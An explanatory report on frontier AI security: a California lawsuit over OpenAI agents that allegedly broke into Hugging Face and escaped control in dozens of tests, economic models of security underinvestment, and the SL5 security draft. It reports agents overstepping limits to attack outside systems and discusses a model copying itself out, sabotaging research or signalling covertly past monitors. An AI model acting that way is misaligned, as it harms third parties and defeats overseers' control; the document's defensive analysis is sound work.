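Schneier asked in August why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of control and disabled a large part of the early internet. Charging OpenAI would be difficult because the law mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

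On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and also accused them of creating a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, that OpenAI ignored warning signs, and that it misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

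The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has tested these claims yet. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but other developers and potential victims can't judge that without information about them.

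OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*) and argued that the problem faces "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The admissions by Anthropic and Meta support the second claim, but they don't address the allegation that OpenAI saw warnings in its own systems and continued testing.

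California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could also count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also seeks any profits from the alleged violations and court orders compelling OpenAI to change its practices. Those orders could affect how OpenAI tests its models far more than the penalties would.

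## Why firms acting alone underinvest in security

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the cost fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the tests. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A company deciding how much to spend on security compares the spending with its own expected losses, and has little reason to count those of its customers, partners or the public. It can therefore make a sensible decision for itself and still spend too little for society as a whole.

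### Two firms that can infect each other

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) opens with the example of airlines. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. Computer networks have the same problem.

In the simplest version of their model, two identical firms each decide whether to pay *c* for protection. An unprotected firm has a chance *p* of a breach that starts in its own systems and costs it *L*. Protection removes that risk. But if the firm's partner is unprotected, there is a chance *q* that the partner has a breach that spreads to the firm, and the firm's own protection does nothing to prevent this.

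If the partner is protected, the firm pays *c* with protection and expects to lose *pL* without it. It invests if

*c* < *pL*.

If the partner is unprotected, the firm's expected cost is *c* + *qL* with protection and *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* without. The factor (1 − *p*) is there because a breach through the partner adds nothing if the firm has already had one of its own. The firm now invests only if

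*c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*.

This limit is lower because protection is worth less to a firm that may suffer a breach anyway. Suppose *L* = 100, *p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.2 and *c* = 35. The firm would pay up to 40 for protection if its partner is protected, but only up to 32 if its partner isn't. Its expected costs are:

| | Partner invests | Partner does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | 35 | 55 |
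| Firm does not invest | 40 | 52 |

If both firms invest in security, each has an expected cost of 35, and a firm that stopped investing would raise its own to 40. If neither invests, each has an expected cost of 52, and a firm that started investing alone would raise its own to 55. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Two well-run firms can therefore remain in the outcome where neither invests, which costs each of them 17 more.

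A small subsidy, slightly more than 3, would persuade one firm to invest, and the other would then follow without one. A firm might even invest first without a subsidy if it could prove to the other that it had done so, which is one reason credible audits are valuable.

If protection cost 45, persuasion would not work. Both firms would be better off if both invested, at 45 each instead of 52, but each would do better still by letting the other pay and expecting to lose 40. They would need an enforceable agreement.

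The incentive to invest weakens as the number of unprotected partners grows. If each one independently adds the same 20% risk, the most a firm would pay falls from 32 with one such partner to about 13 with five and 4 with ten. But firms can also lead one another to invest. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the model to unequal firms and worked out when a change by some leads the rest to follow. A later paper by the same pair, also called *Interdependent Security*, showed that the smallest group able to tip everyone into investing is also the cheapest to persuade. In cloud computing, that group could be a single host. If a breach can spread to tenants from their host but not from one another, protecting the host raises what every tenant is willing to pay for its own protection.

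The model assumes that firms know the probabilities, care only about average cost and choose without an agreement. It also assumes that protection is all or nothing and that attackers don't react. Real attackers may move on to unprotected firms, which would give each firm more reason to invest. The most important assumption is that a firm can suffer the loss only once. If every breach cost the full 100, two unprotected firms would each expect to lose 60, and either would gain by investing alone at 55. The assumption suits the theft of an AI model's weights, because a second thief usually adds less harm than the first, but it is a poor fit for repeated outages.

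### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Kunreuther and Heal's firms each protect their own systems. Often, though, several firms rely on the same protection, and how much they contribute depends on how their efforts combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied to computer systems a distinction that the economist Jack Hirshleifer had drawn in 1983:

| Kind of protection | What determines the result | Example in AI |
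|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of everyone's work | Many companies check the code of an open-source serving program |
| Weakest link | The least careful participant | Several hosts hold copies of one model's weights, and a thief needs only one |
| Best shot | The single best effort | One research team finds a flaw in the NVIDIA toolkit, and NVIDIA's patch then protects everyone |

When security depends on firms' total effort, Varian found that the firm with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free-ride, benefiting without contributing. Suppose ten companies rely on the same program, a failure would cost each of them $10 million, and spending *x* million dollars on checking the program reduces the chance of failure to *e*^(−*x*). A company paying alone would stop at $2.3 million, because beyond that another dollar would reduce its expected loss by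 less than a dollar. The chance of failure would then be 10%. The ten companies together stand to lose $100 million, so they would do best to spend $4.6 million and reduce the chance to 1%. Including expected losses, the group's total cost would be $12.3 million with the lower spending and $5.6 million with the higher.

Best-shot protection has the same problem. In both cases, the work may also fall to the firm with the most to gain, even when another firm could do it more cheaply.

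When security depends on the weakest firm, free-riding is pointless because a firm that does less also reduces its own protection. But no firm gains by doing more than the least motivated one, so reliability tends to fall as the group becomes larger and more varied. Many levels of effort are stable, including none at all. Varian thought firms would likely settle at the highest stable level because they all prefer it. Kunreuther and Heal's example is a reason to be less confident, since firms that don't trust one another can get stuck at a low level.

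In Harrison and Hirshleifer's laboratory experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, people contributed to a common good under each of the three rules. As the theory predicts, they free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

The remedies also differ. Varian showed that when security depends on firms' total effort, a court or regulator could make the firm that can prevent failure most cheaply pay for everyone else's losses. When security depends on the weakest link, it should set a standard of care and make any firm that falls below it pay for the damage. The standard also gives firms one level of effort to aim for among the many that would be stable.

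### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

A report of an attack, like a patch, can protect every company that uses it. Since the late 1990s the US government has encouraged companies to exchange such reports through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), most of which serve a single industry.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that can each benefit from part of what the other spends on security. In the model, sharing information always reduces the firms' costs but doesn't always make them safer. In one example, a firm with a possible loss of 100 spends 9 on security when it acts alone and faces a 10% chance of a breach. If it receives information equivalent to 1 unit of its partner's spending, it spends only about 6 and its risk falls to 7%. In another example, the firm cuts its spending so far that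 its risk rises from 0.185% to 0.194%, although it still saves money overall.

When Gordon and colleagues let the firms choose how much to share, the only stable outcome was no sharing. A firm benefits only from the information it receives, and the information it sends lets its partner spend less, which leaves the partner with less to send back. Firms withhold information even though sharing is free in the model and neither firm gains from the other's misfortune. Real companies also worry about their reputation and about helping competitors.

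Gordon and colleagues proposed charging each member of a sharing group for the other members' actual losses. Each member would also receive a fixed subsidy equal to what those losses would average if everyone behaved ideally. Each firm would then have as much reason to prevent the others' breaches as its own. AI developers seem unlikely to accept this, because the group would have to measure each member's losses and know how spending affects its risk.

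Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) were more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. They started with the harm that sharing can do to the firm that reports. In January 2003, for example, Next Generation Software Services broke off relations with the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), a US reporting centre, claiming that CERT had passed details of flaws to third parties, including potential competitors. But reporting can also bring in business by making customers more confident in a whole industry's products.

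In their model, this effect can be strong enough for competing firms to share voluntarily, and when one firm shares more, it encourages the other to do the same. Large firms that sell similar products benefit most. But firms still share less than would be best for society, even when they coordinate to maximise their joint profits. Free-riding can also return if shared information reduces a competitor's cost per sale, because the competitor can then charge less.

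Frontier developers seem to fit the optimistic case, since they are large and sell similar products, but that case depends on customers rewarding security, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Mercor lost Meta's business after its breach, yet was soon discussing a much higher valuation. Sharing an incident report may also reveal a developer's research plans, or errors that a court could later consider. Developers probably have the most reason to share these reports when an outsider is attacking all of them, and the least when the incident is their own fault.

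### When everyone runs the same software

When many companies use the same software and hardware, they are more likely to fail together, which is another risk that no single buyer takes into account. Jain and colleagues put NVIDIA's share of the accelerator market at about 92%, so a serious flaw in its products could affect most of the industry at once. AI models can also spread failures within a company. Gekker and colleagues pointed out that a company may use the same model for customer service, software development and data analysis, so one failure can affect all three.

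A company that chooses the most popular program usually has good reasons, such as better testing and staff who already know it. Using different software also reduces some risks more than others. Suppose ten developers each face a 5% chance of a breach in a year. If they use unrelated systems, all ten will almost certainly not fail in the same year, but there is a 40% chance that at least one will. If they share one system and a breach exposes them all, the chance that at least one fails and the chance that all ten fail are both 5%. Variety therefore helps against outages and sabotage, because some services keep running. It helps much less against the theft of weights if a single stolen frontier model is enough to cause serious public harm.

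The other argument for sharing is that a large host can afford better security than its customers. Much of the cost of security is fixed. A $10 million-a-year team that protects 1,000 customers costs each of them $10,000 a year, and few small companies could hire such a team themselves. Gal-Or and Ghose noted that many firms hire outside security providers hoping for greater efficiency. Varian's result for total effort also supports sharing, since it implies that the party that can do the work most cheaply should do it.

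If moving to a shared host reduced each developer's risk from 5% to 1%, there would also be a 1% chance that all of them fail together. That trade-off is good for most customers but less attractive for hospitals or banks that need a backup. A host with many valuable tenants also attracts stronger attackers.

A host, too, may underinvest even if it can provide better security, because it bears only part of its customers' losses. Making it pay for all those losses would correct this in theory, but Varian warned that generous compensation can make victims careless or even eager to claim. A host can keep the advantages of scale while limiting the damage from failures, for instance by separating tenants with independent barriers and trying each update on a few machines first.

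### State attackers, public harm and fast releases

These models apply to any industry that depends on computers. AI developers have three further problems. The first is that foreign states want what they have.

Varian also modelled a contest between a defender and an attacker. If defence is cheap relative to what the defender stands to lose, the defender spends just enough to make the attacker give up. If attacking is cheaper relative to what the attacker stands to gain, the defender has to spend as much as it can, and the attacker still keeps trying. A company facing a state is often in the second situation, since the state may value a model for military or intelligence reasons and has a far larger budget.

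Gekker and colleagues estimated that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. SL5 would also require help from national security agencies, for example with counterintelligence and secure sites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers lack governments' access to classified intelligence about threats.

Second, a theft could harm people who have no dealings with the developer. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, a thief doesn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage a developer to release a model safely.

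Suppose a theft would cost a developer $5 billion and the public another $20 billion, and a security measure would reduce the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. On average, the measure would save the developer $100 million a year, and the developer and the public combined $500 million. If it cost $300 million a year, the developer would reject it, even though it would save society far more than it cost.

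The third problem is that security can delay a release, and a developer that waits alone may lose customers to competitors. If all developers waited, none would fall behind. This resembles the version of Kunreuther and Heal's example in which protection costs 45, where everyone would gain from an agreement but each would be tempted to break it. Gekker and colleagues warned that global competition might discourage security investments for this reason.

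A developer also can't easily postpone the spending until its models become dangerous. AI Lab Watch, a site that assesses developers' safety practices, argued that a company can't simply start operating at SL5 when it needs to. It also argued that weak security makes the race worse, because a developer can't risk slowing down for safety if a rival can immediately steal its model that greatly speeds up AI research.

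Better security could also intensify racing between developers. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that developers will compete harder for a lead if nobody can steal it, because the lead is then worth more. This is a reason to combine security with limits on racing. Developers should still protect their weights, since easy theft would give dangerous models to people who have not agreed to any limits.

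### How experts ranked the remedies

Gekker and colleagues asked experts in 2026 which improvements to AI security mattered most. They invited 30 people to initial interviews and spoke to five. These interviews helped them list 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then added to the list and rated the projects. Seven others estimated how much effort each project would take.

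The workshop participants rated importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions given to participants, and took the average. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1)).

The table shows the scores of selected projects.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
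|---|---|---|
| A US strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government sharing of threat intelligence with developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Public-private partnerships for large security investments | 38.50 | 0.17 |
| Organisations for sharing information, such as an ISAC for AI | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Protocols for reporting incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |
| Technical security standards | 32.50 | 0.54 |
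| A public collection of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The researchers merged the three sharing projects into one area, which they ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The second place comes from the score for intelligence passed from government to developers. Participants gave a lower score to organisations through which companies share with one another, although these still ranked seventh before the merger. Partnerships ranked sixth for importance and outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness.

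Small differences in these rankings mean little. Because a 5 counts for 100 and a 4 for 10, one person switching between them could move a project's average by more than six points. If one participant had given intelligence sharing a 4 instead of a 5, it would have dropped from second to fifth or lower. Participants did agree more closely than usual about intelligence sharing, and more than they did about deterrence. Gekker and colleagues acknowledged that the groups were small and that recruiting through professional networks may have biased the results.

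Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the subject. Three worked for Irregular, the testing company involved in the Anthropic and Meta incidents, and two of them had co-founded it and owned shares. Irregular sells security assessments and helped design the study. The paper discloses that its recommendations on audits, attack testing, standards and partnerships could expand Irregular's market. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers check the work with these interests in mind. The conflict is some reason for caution about the case for partnerships, but the disclosure doesn't list information sharing among the recommendations that could benefit Irregular.

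### Do rich developers already have reason enough?

Frontier developers already have a reason to protect their models, which are their most valuable property. Jain and colleagues noted that for many providers the model is the entire product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is limited evidence that developers' own incentives are enough, because a skilled thief may leave no trace and a victim may stay silent.

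Underinvestment is less severe in some cases because a wealthy developer may pay for a good deal of shared protection without any agreement. In the earlier example of ten companies sharing a program, suppose one company stood to lose $50 million and the others still stood to lose $10 million each. That company would spend $3.9 million on checking by itself, which would reduce the chance of failure to 2%. The best level for the group would be about 0.7%, so the gap would be much narrower than before.

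A firm's wealth helps less when security depends on the least protected developer. If several developers have similarly capable models, a thief can target the one with the weakest security. Security varies between developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to protecting model weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

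Private incentives are also weakest against the most capable attackers. A developer loses sales if a competitor steals its model, but may lose few if a foreign intelligence agency secretly uses a stolen copy. Either theft could seriously harm the public. The objection is therefore strongest for ordinary crime and commercial espionage. This fits the estimate that private money could take developers to SL3 or SL4 but not to SL5.

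Other industries have dealt with this kind of gap through common rules. RAND reviewed compliance regimes in high-risk industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the regimes' founders had believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. That belief doesn't prove that AI needs the same treatment. Gekker and colleagues suggested that governments share the cost of protection that developers would not buy on their own, or set minimum requirements for every developer. A minimum requirement would stop developers from gaining an advantage by spending less on security, but only within the countries that enforced it.

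## A shared security standard: the SL5 draft

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of a standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. The standard is voluntary, and they expect to revise it heavily, but it sets out in some detail what developers, their hosts and their suppliers would have to do to defend against the most capable states.

### Who wrote it and why

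The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Lisa Thiergart leads the task force with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. It had around 40 members in May 2025, two months after it began. By March 2026 its technical group alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. A second group, made up of senior security leaders, advises on direction.

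The contributors who agreed to be named include Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer; Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA); and Jason Clinton, who had defended Anthropic's policy on insiders. The list also includes former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, but nobody described as a current Google employee. The list was unfinished, and being named doesn't imply agreement with the whole draft, so the list is weak evidence that any of these companies would adopt the standard.

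The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. A developer could make all the preparations and never put SL5 into effect. The Task Force is mainly thinking of a company whose AI is close to doing AI research without human help, because other states would then have the strongest reasons to steal or sabotage that AI.

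Anthropic thinks this could plausibly happen as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the Task Force's target. The Institute for Security and Technology's introductory page for the project, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says SL5 will probably arrive too late on the default path.

### What the draft protects, and from whom

The draft assumes the attacker that RAND defined for SL5, which has about 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The attacker can also use a state's infrastructure and the access that the state has built up over decades.

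Besides the weights, Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the research and software that would help a rival build a similar model. They also want to protect the data going into a model, which an attacker could poison, and its answers, which an attacker could use to imitate it. The draft covers sabotage and disruption as well as theft. It also counts a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider, since the model might try to copy itself out or spoil the research it is helping with. Many of the defences against states should help against such a model, but version 0.1 has none designed for it.

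### A network with no internet connection

The draft has five parts, covering networks, machines, buildings, staff and supplies. Its rules for machines would give accelerators control over their own memory, so that a compromised host couldn't read the weights.

The network part starts with an air gap, meaning the network where a developer trains and uses its most sensitive models has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. This network can span several sites, including offices in a city, as long as every site meets the full standard. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose it.

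This network contains smaller areas called weight enclaves. Any work that needs the weights, such as training a model, running it or studying its internal workings, happens there. Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and programmers can't write and try out code there interactively. Experiments that a model designs run in a confined environment outside the enclave.

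An air gap would have limited some of the attacks described earlier. The malicious LiteLLM release could not have sent stolen passwords to criminals, and OpenAI's agents could not have reached the internet through their package server.

### How long copying the weights would take

An enclave must send out some data because researchers need the model's answers, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights in that traffic. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to cap the speed at which data can leave. Because a model's weights are far larger than its useful answers, the cap can let the answers through and still slow the theft of the weights, even if nobody notices it.

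The time a thief needs to copy the weights is the size of the file divided by the speed of the link. If the weights take up 4 terabytes (4 × 10¹² bytes) and the link is capped at 100 kilobytes (10⁵ bytes) a second, copying them out would take 4 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 463 days.

The cap also limits legitimate work. If a token takes up about four bytes and an AI agent writes 50 tokens a second, each agent needs 200 bytes a second to send out everything it writes.

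| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy out 4 terabytes | Agents that could send out all their text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes a second | 12.7 years | 50 |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 463 days | 500 |
| 1 megabyte a second | 46 days | 5,000 |
| 100 megabytes a second | 11 hours | 500,000 |

Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to choose a cap that suits the size of its model. They suggest ways to get more work done under a low cap, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning and sending only the final answer. If nine-tenths of the text were reasoning, removing it would let a cap of 100 kilobytes a second support 5,000 agents instead of 500. An enclave could also send out only a broad plan for an experiment and have a less capable model outside carry it out.

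A thief also has ways to save time. Storing the weights at a quarter of their original precision usually leaves a usable model and would cut the theft from 463 days to 116. A thief with access to four enclaves holding the same model could leak a different quarter from each, cutting the time further to 29 days. But using only a tenth of the link's capacity to avoid attention would take ten times as long. In every case, the thief would still have to get the data out of the air-gapped network.

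The cap does very little to protect ideas. A 20-kilobyte note explaining a new training method would cross the same link in a fifth of a second, so the developer would have to rely on the air gap and its staff to keep such ideas secret.

The design also doesn't suit a public chatbot. Sending 50 tokens a second to each of a million people would take 200 megabytes a second, enough bandwidth to copy out the weights in under six hours. The air gap rules out a public connection anyway. Thiergart wondered in 2025 whether a company could serve a model at all under SL5. The draft provides only for internal use. A developer that adopted it would presumably keep its strongest models for its own research and sell access to other models under lighter protection.

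### Windowless rooms and people in pairs

For buildings, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US rules for rooms in which officials handle highly classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, usually without windows. The rules ban wireless devices, so everything inside is wired. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

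Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a skilled spy can use to reconstruct what it is processing. The racks holding the weights would need shielding that weakens these signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary the signals to send messages out. Traffic from an enclave to another building must travel in hardened, alarmed conduit even when it is encrypted, which is stricter than the usual government rule.

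The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels by what they can access. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the US security clearance form. At the upper levels, the company also interviews the person and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People at the third level report foreign contacts, those at the fourth also give notice of travel, and those at the fifth also accept limits on what they do after leaving.

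Only people at the fifth level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Two people must also approve important operations on the weights. NIST, whose security rules the draft builds on, suggests rotating such duties, because a spy who always works with the same colleague needs to win over only that person.

Suppliers' employees need an escort as well. Anthropic's 2025 policy left some doubt about whether a host's technicians counted as insiders. The draft would remove much of that doubt because its rules depend on a person's clearance, whoever employs them. They would also be expensive for the host, since keeping two people in one building around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time staff before holidays and illness.

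### Checking suppliers and data

Developers would keep an inventory of their suppliers, ranked by how much damage each could do, and pass their security requirements down to subcontractors. They would also investigate suppliers several steps removed. Before accepting a batch of accelerators, they would test a sample to confirm, for example, that the chips refuse unsigned firmware. If an outside component was too risky, they could have it rebuilt.

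Thiergart and colleagues treat data in much the same way as hardware, because an attacker can plant text or code that changes a model's behaviour when the model trains on it or reads it. All outside data would first go to a physically separate holding area. Automatic detectors would look for signs of an attack, and people would review what the detectors flagged. The developer would also record which version of a detector had checked which data, so that it could recheck the data when detectors improved.

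The volume of data makes this difficult. Suppose a developer collects 10 billion documents for training and its detector wrongly flags one in 10,000. Reviewers would have a million harmless documents to read, which at a minute each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. The draft lets them review just a sample, which is practical, but the developer then learns more about the detector's reliability than about any particular document. A determined attacker can also still fool any existing detector.

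### Why it builds on an existing catalogue

The draft is an overlay on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies choose to. Many of the controls have blanks for an organisation to fill in. An overlay fills them in for a particular purpose and adds guidance. For example, one control requires diverse technologies for certain components, but the organisation decides which components. Thiergart and colleagues choose the encryption devices between sites, which is the basis for their rule about two manufacturers.

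The SL5 draft gives three reasons for being written as an overlay on an existing control catalogue. High-security organisations have long experience with the catalogue, those that already use it can adopt the overlay more easily, and readers can see at once what SL5 adds. This also helps hosts, since a cloud provider that sells to the US government already has staff and paperwork organised around these controls.

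Version 0.1 covers 43 controls. Most of the other controls SL5 needs already exist in government standards, and later versions will match them with Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information. NIST cautions that such matching can be subjective and that controls in different frameworks don't always correspond one to one.

An overlay can also leave too much unspecified. Thiergart and colleagues require tests of whether data can escape from an enclave but don't say how often to run them, and they give no figure for the bandwidth cap. Two developers could therefore both claim to follow the control and have very different protection.

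The 43 controls come first because they take longest to put in place. A company can't quickly add shielding to a finished data centre or a security feature to a chip already in production. If a shielded building takes two years to design and construct, a developer that wants to use it at the end of 2028 has to start by the end of 2026. The Task Force therefore asks companies to spend money on an option they may never use.

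### What the Task Force has not settled

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. An employer can check public records and interview referees, but it can't search intelligence files to see whether someone is a foreign agent. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it can monitor employees. The Task Force has not yet decided what counts as an equivalent check for someone from another country. A government could help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

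They are also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state, even with two encryption devices. The draft already forbids direct network connections between enclaves and confines each enclave to one building. Large transfers between enclaves must travel on hand-carried encrypted disks.

A van carrying a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) of disks on a ten-hour journey moves about 28 gigabytes a second on average, but it delivers all the data at once, hours late. A training run spread over several sites normally exchanges updates continually. If each training step takes 20 seconds, sites that exchange disks once a day will each complete 4,320 steps between deliveries. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges as a speculative possibility for one type of training, and accept that the rule may make distributed training infeasible. A developer would then have to fit its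 largest training runs into a single building, and power and space for such buildings are scarce.

Data screening is the other major gap. The draft requires developers to invest in research on better detectors, but that research may not succeed.

### The cost to research speed

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that government security methods fit AI companies badly. US security clearances took too long, a very high proportion of technical staff were not US citizens, and keeping information in tight compartments, as intelligence agencies do, would reduce productivity too much. She also said that few leading engineers would move to a remote desert site to work beside the machines. The draft reflects these objections by replacing clearances with private vetting and allowing offices in places like San Francisco.

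Much of the friction would remain. Researchers could no longer download a new software package in seconds, change code while it was working on the weights, or invite an uncleared colleague to look at a problem. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much this would slow a frontier developer. Anthropic built its prototype secure research environment partly to measure this.

Whether SL5 helps a company in a race depends heavily on how much it slows research. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and SL5 would make its research 20% slower, losing it 2.4 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the developer would gain on balance only if SL5 reduced the yearly chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points, because 40% of six months is 2.4 months. With a 5% slowdown, the reduction would need to be more than 10 points. This calculation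 leaves out any harm to the public, which would justify a larger slowdown.

Automation could make these restrictions less disruptive. Windowless rooms don't affect AI agents, and an agent can work on something else while its code is checked. The draft therefore suits a company where agents do most of the research better than one that depends on people experimenting freely. But thousands of agents would also produce much more text to send through the bandwidth cap. Raising the cap would speed up research but reduce the time a thief would need.

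### What companies have to do now

Current practice is far from SL5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 4 December that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below SL3. Thiergart had put most frontier developers at roughly that level a year and a half earlier. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August Anthropic itself had said that its security for its more capable models was not good enough, and that no frontier developer met the standard it had in mind.

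Little of what guides companies today is as specific as the SL5 draft, though some of it has more legal force.

| Measure | Legal force | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft | Voluntary | The developer's own security officers certify its buildings |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A voluntary way of complying with a binding law | The European Commission's AI Office |
| NIST's overlays for AI | Voluntary for private companies | Nobody, unless a customer or agency makes them a condition |
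| US guidance of October 2026 on test environments | Voluntary | Nobody; the agencies encourage companies to use outside auditors |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | Outside auditors hired by the companies |

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives them a way to show that they comply. Under its security commitment, a company states which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups, and chooses protections to match. The commitment exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and impose fines, so the EU's rules are the hardest in the table to ignore. But they are flexible enough that a company could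 comply and still be far below SL5.

NIST has been developing *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, which build on the same catalogue as the SL5 draft. The overlays address more ordinary situations, such as a business that uses a chatbot or runs AI agents, and include a set for AI developers. A company could use NIST's overlays for its everyday systems and the SL5 draft for its most valuable models without learning two unrelated frameworks.

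CISA, the NSA and a Commerce Department centre for AI standards issued the October 2026 guidance after AI models had escaped from several companies' tests. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the federal government's most detailed advice on securing test environments. The agencies recommend technical barriers, monitoring from outside the test environment and rules on when to shut a test down. They want companies to examine the host machine and the wider network as well as the model, and to search for hidden ways agents could leave one another messages. They also warn against relying only on AI to watch AI. The president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told Congress that month that the leading companies did almost exactly that, because there are too many records for people to read.

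This guidance and the SL5 draft both depend on isolation. The agencies mainly want it to keep a model from attacking outsiders, while the Task Force mainly wants it to keep outsiders away from the model, and an air gap would do both.

On 29 September 2026, companies made voluntary commitments with President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

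The auditors are therefore due to start a month before they have a common standard to apply. That may do little harm if they use the time to learn how each company works, but a company could choose an auditor before knowing how demanding the audit will be. Three of the six companies, Google, NVIDIA and SpaceX, supply infrastructure to other developers, so the standards could cover parts of the stack that a tenant can't inspect. Amazon and Microsoft, which host several of the leading models, are not among the six.

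State laws add a few obligations. From 1 January 2027, Illinois will require large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). California already makes such developers publish a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, and its attorney general can seek penalties if they don't follow it. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to write them into law.

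### Who should do the checking

Self-certification is a weak point of the SL5 draft. A company's chief security officer would decide whether its buildings meet rules that a government body normally enforces for classified intelligence. That officer knows the building well but works for a company that may lose millions of dollars each day its data centre stands idle. Thiergart and colleagues list how much assurance private certification can give as an open question.

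Outside auditors have more independence, although the company still pays them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one developer's policy proposals, considers a third possibility, assessment by a government team. With only about five frontier developers to assess, such a team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It could also know what foreign intelligence services are attempting, which matters more at SL5 than at any lower level. The main disadvantage is that the government would need to hire people whose skills AI companies pay very highly for.

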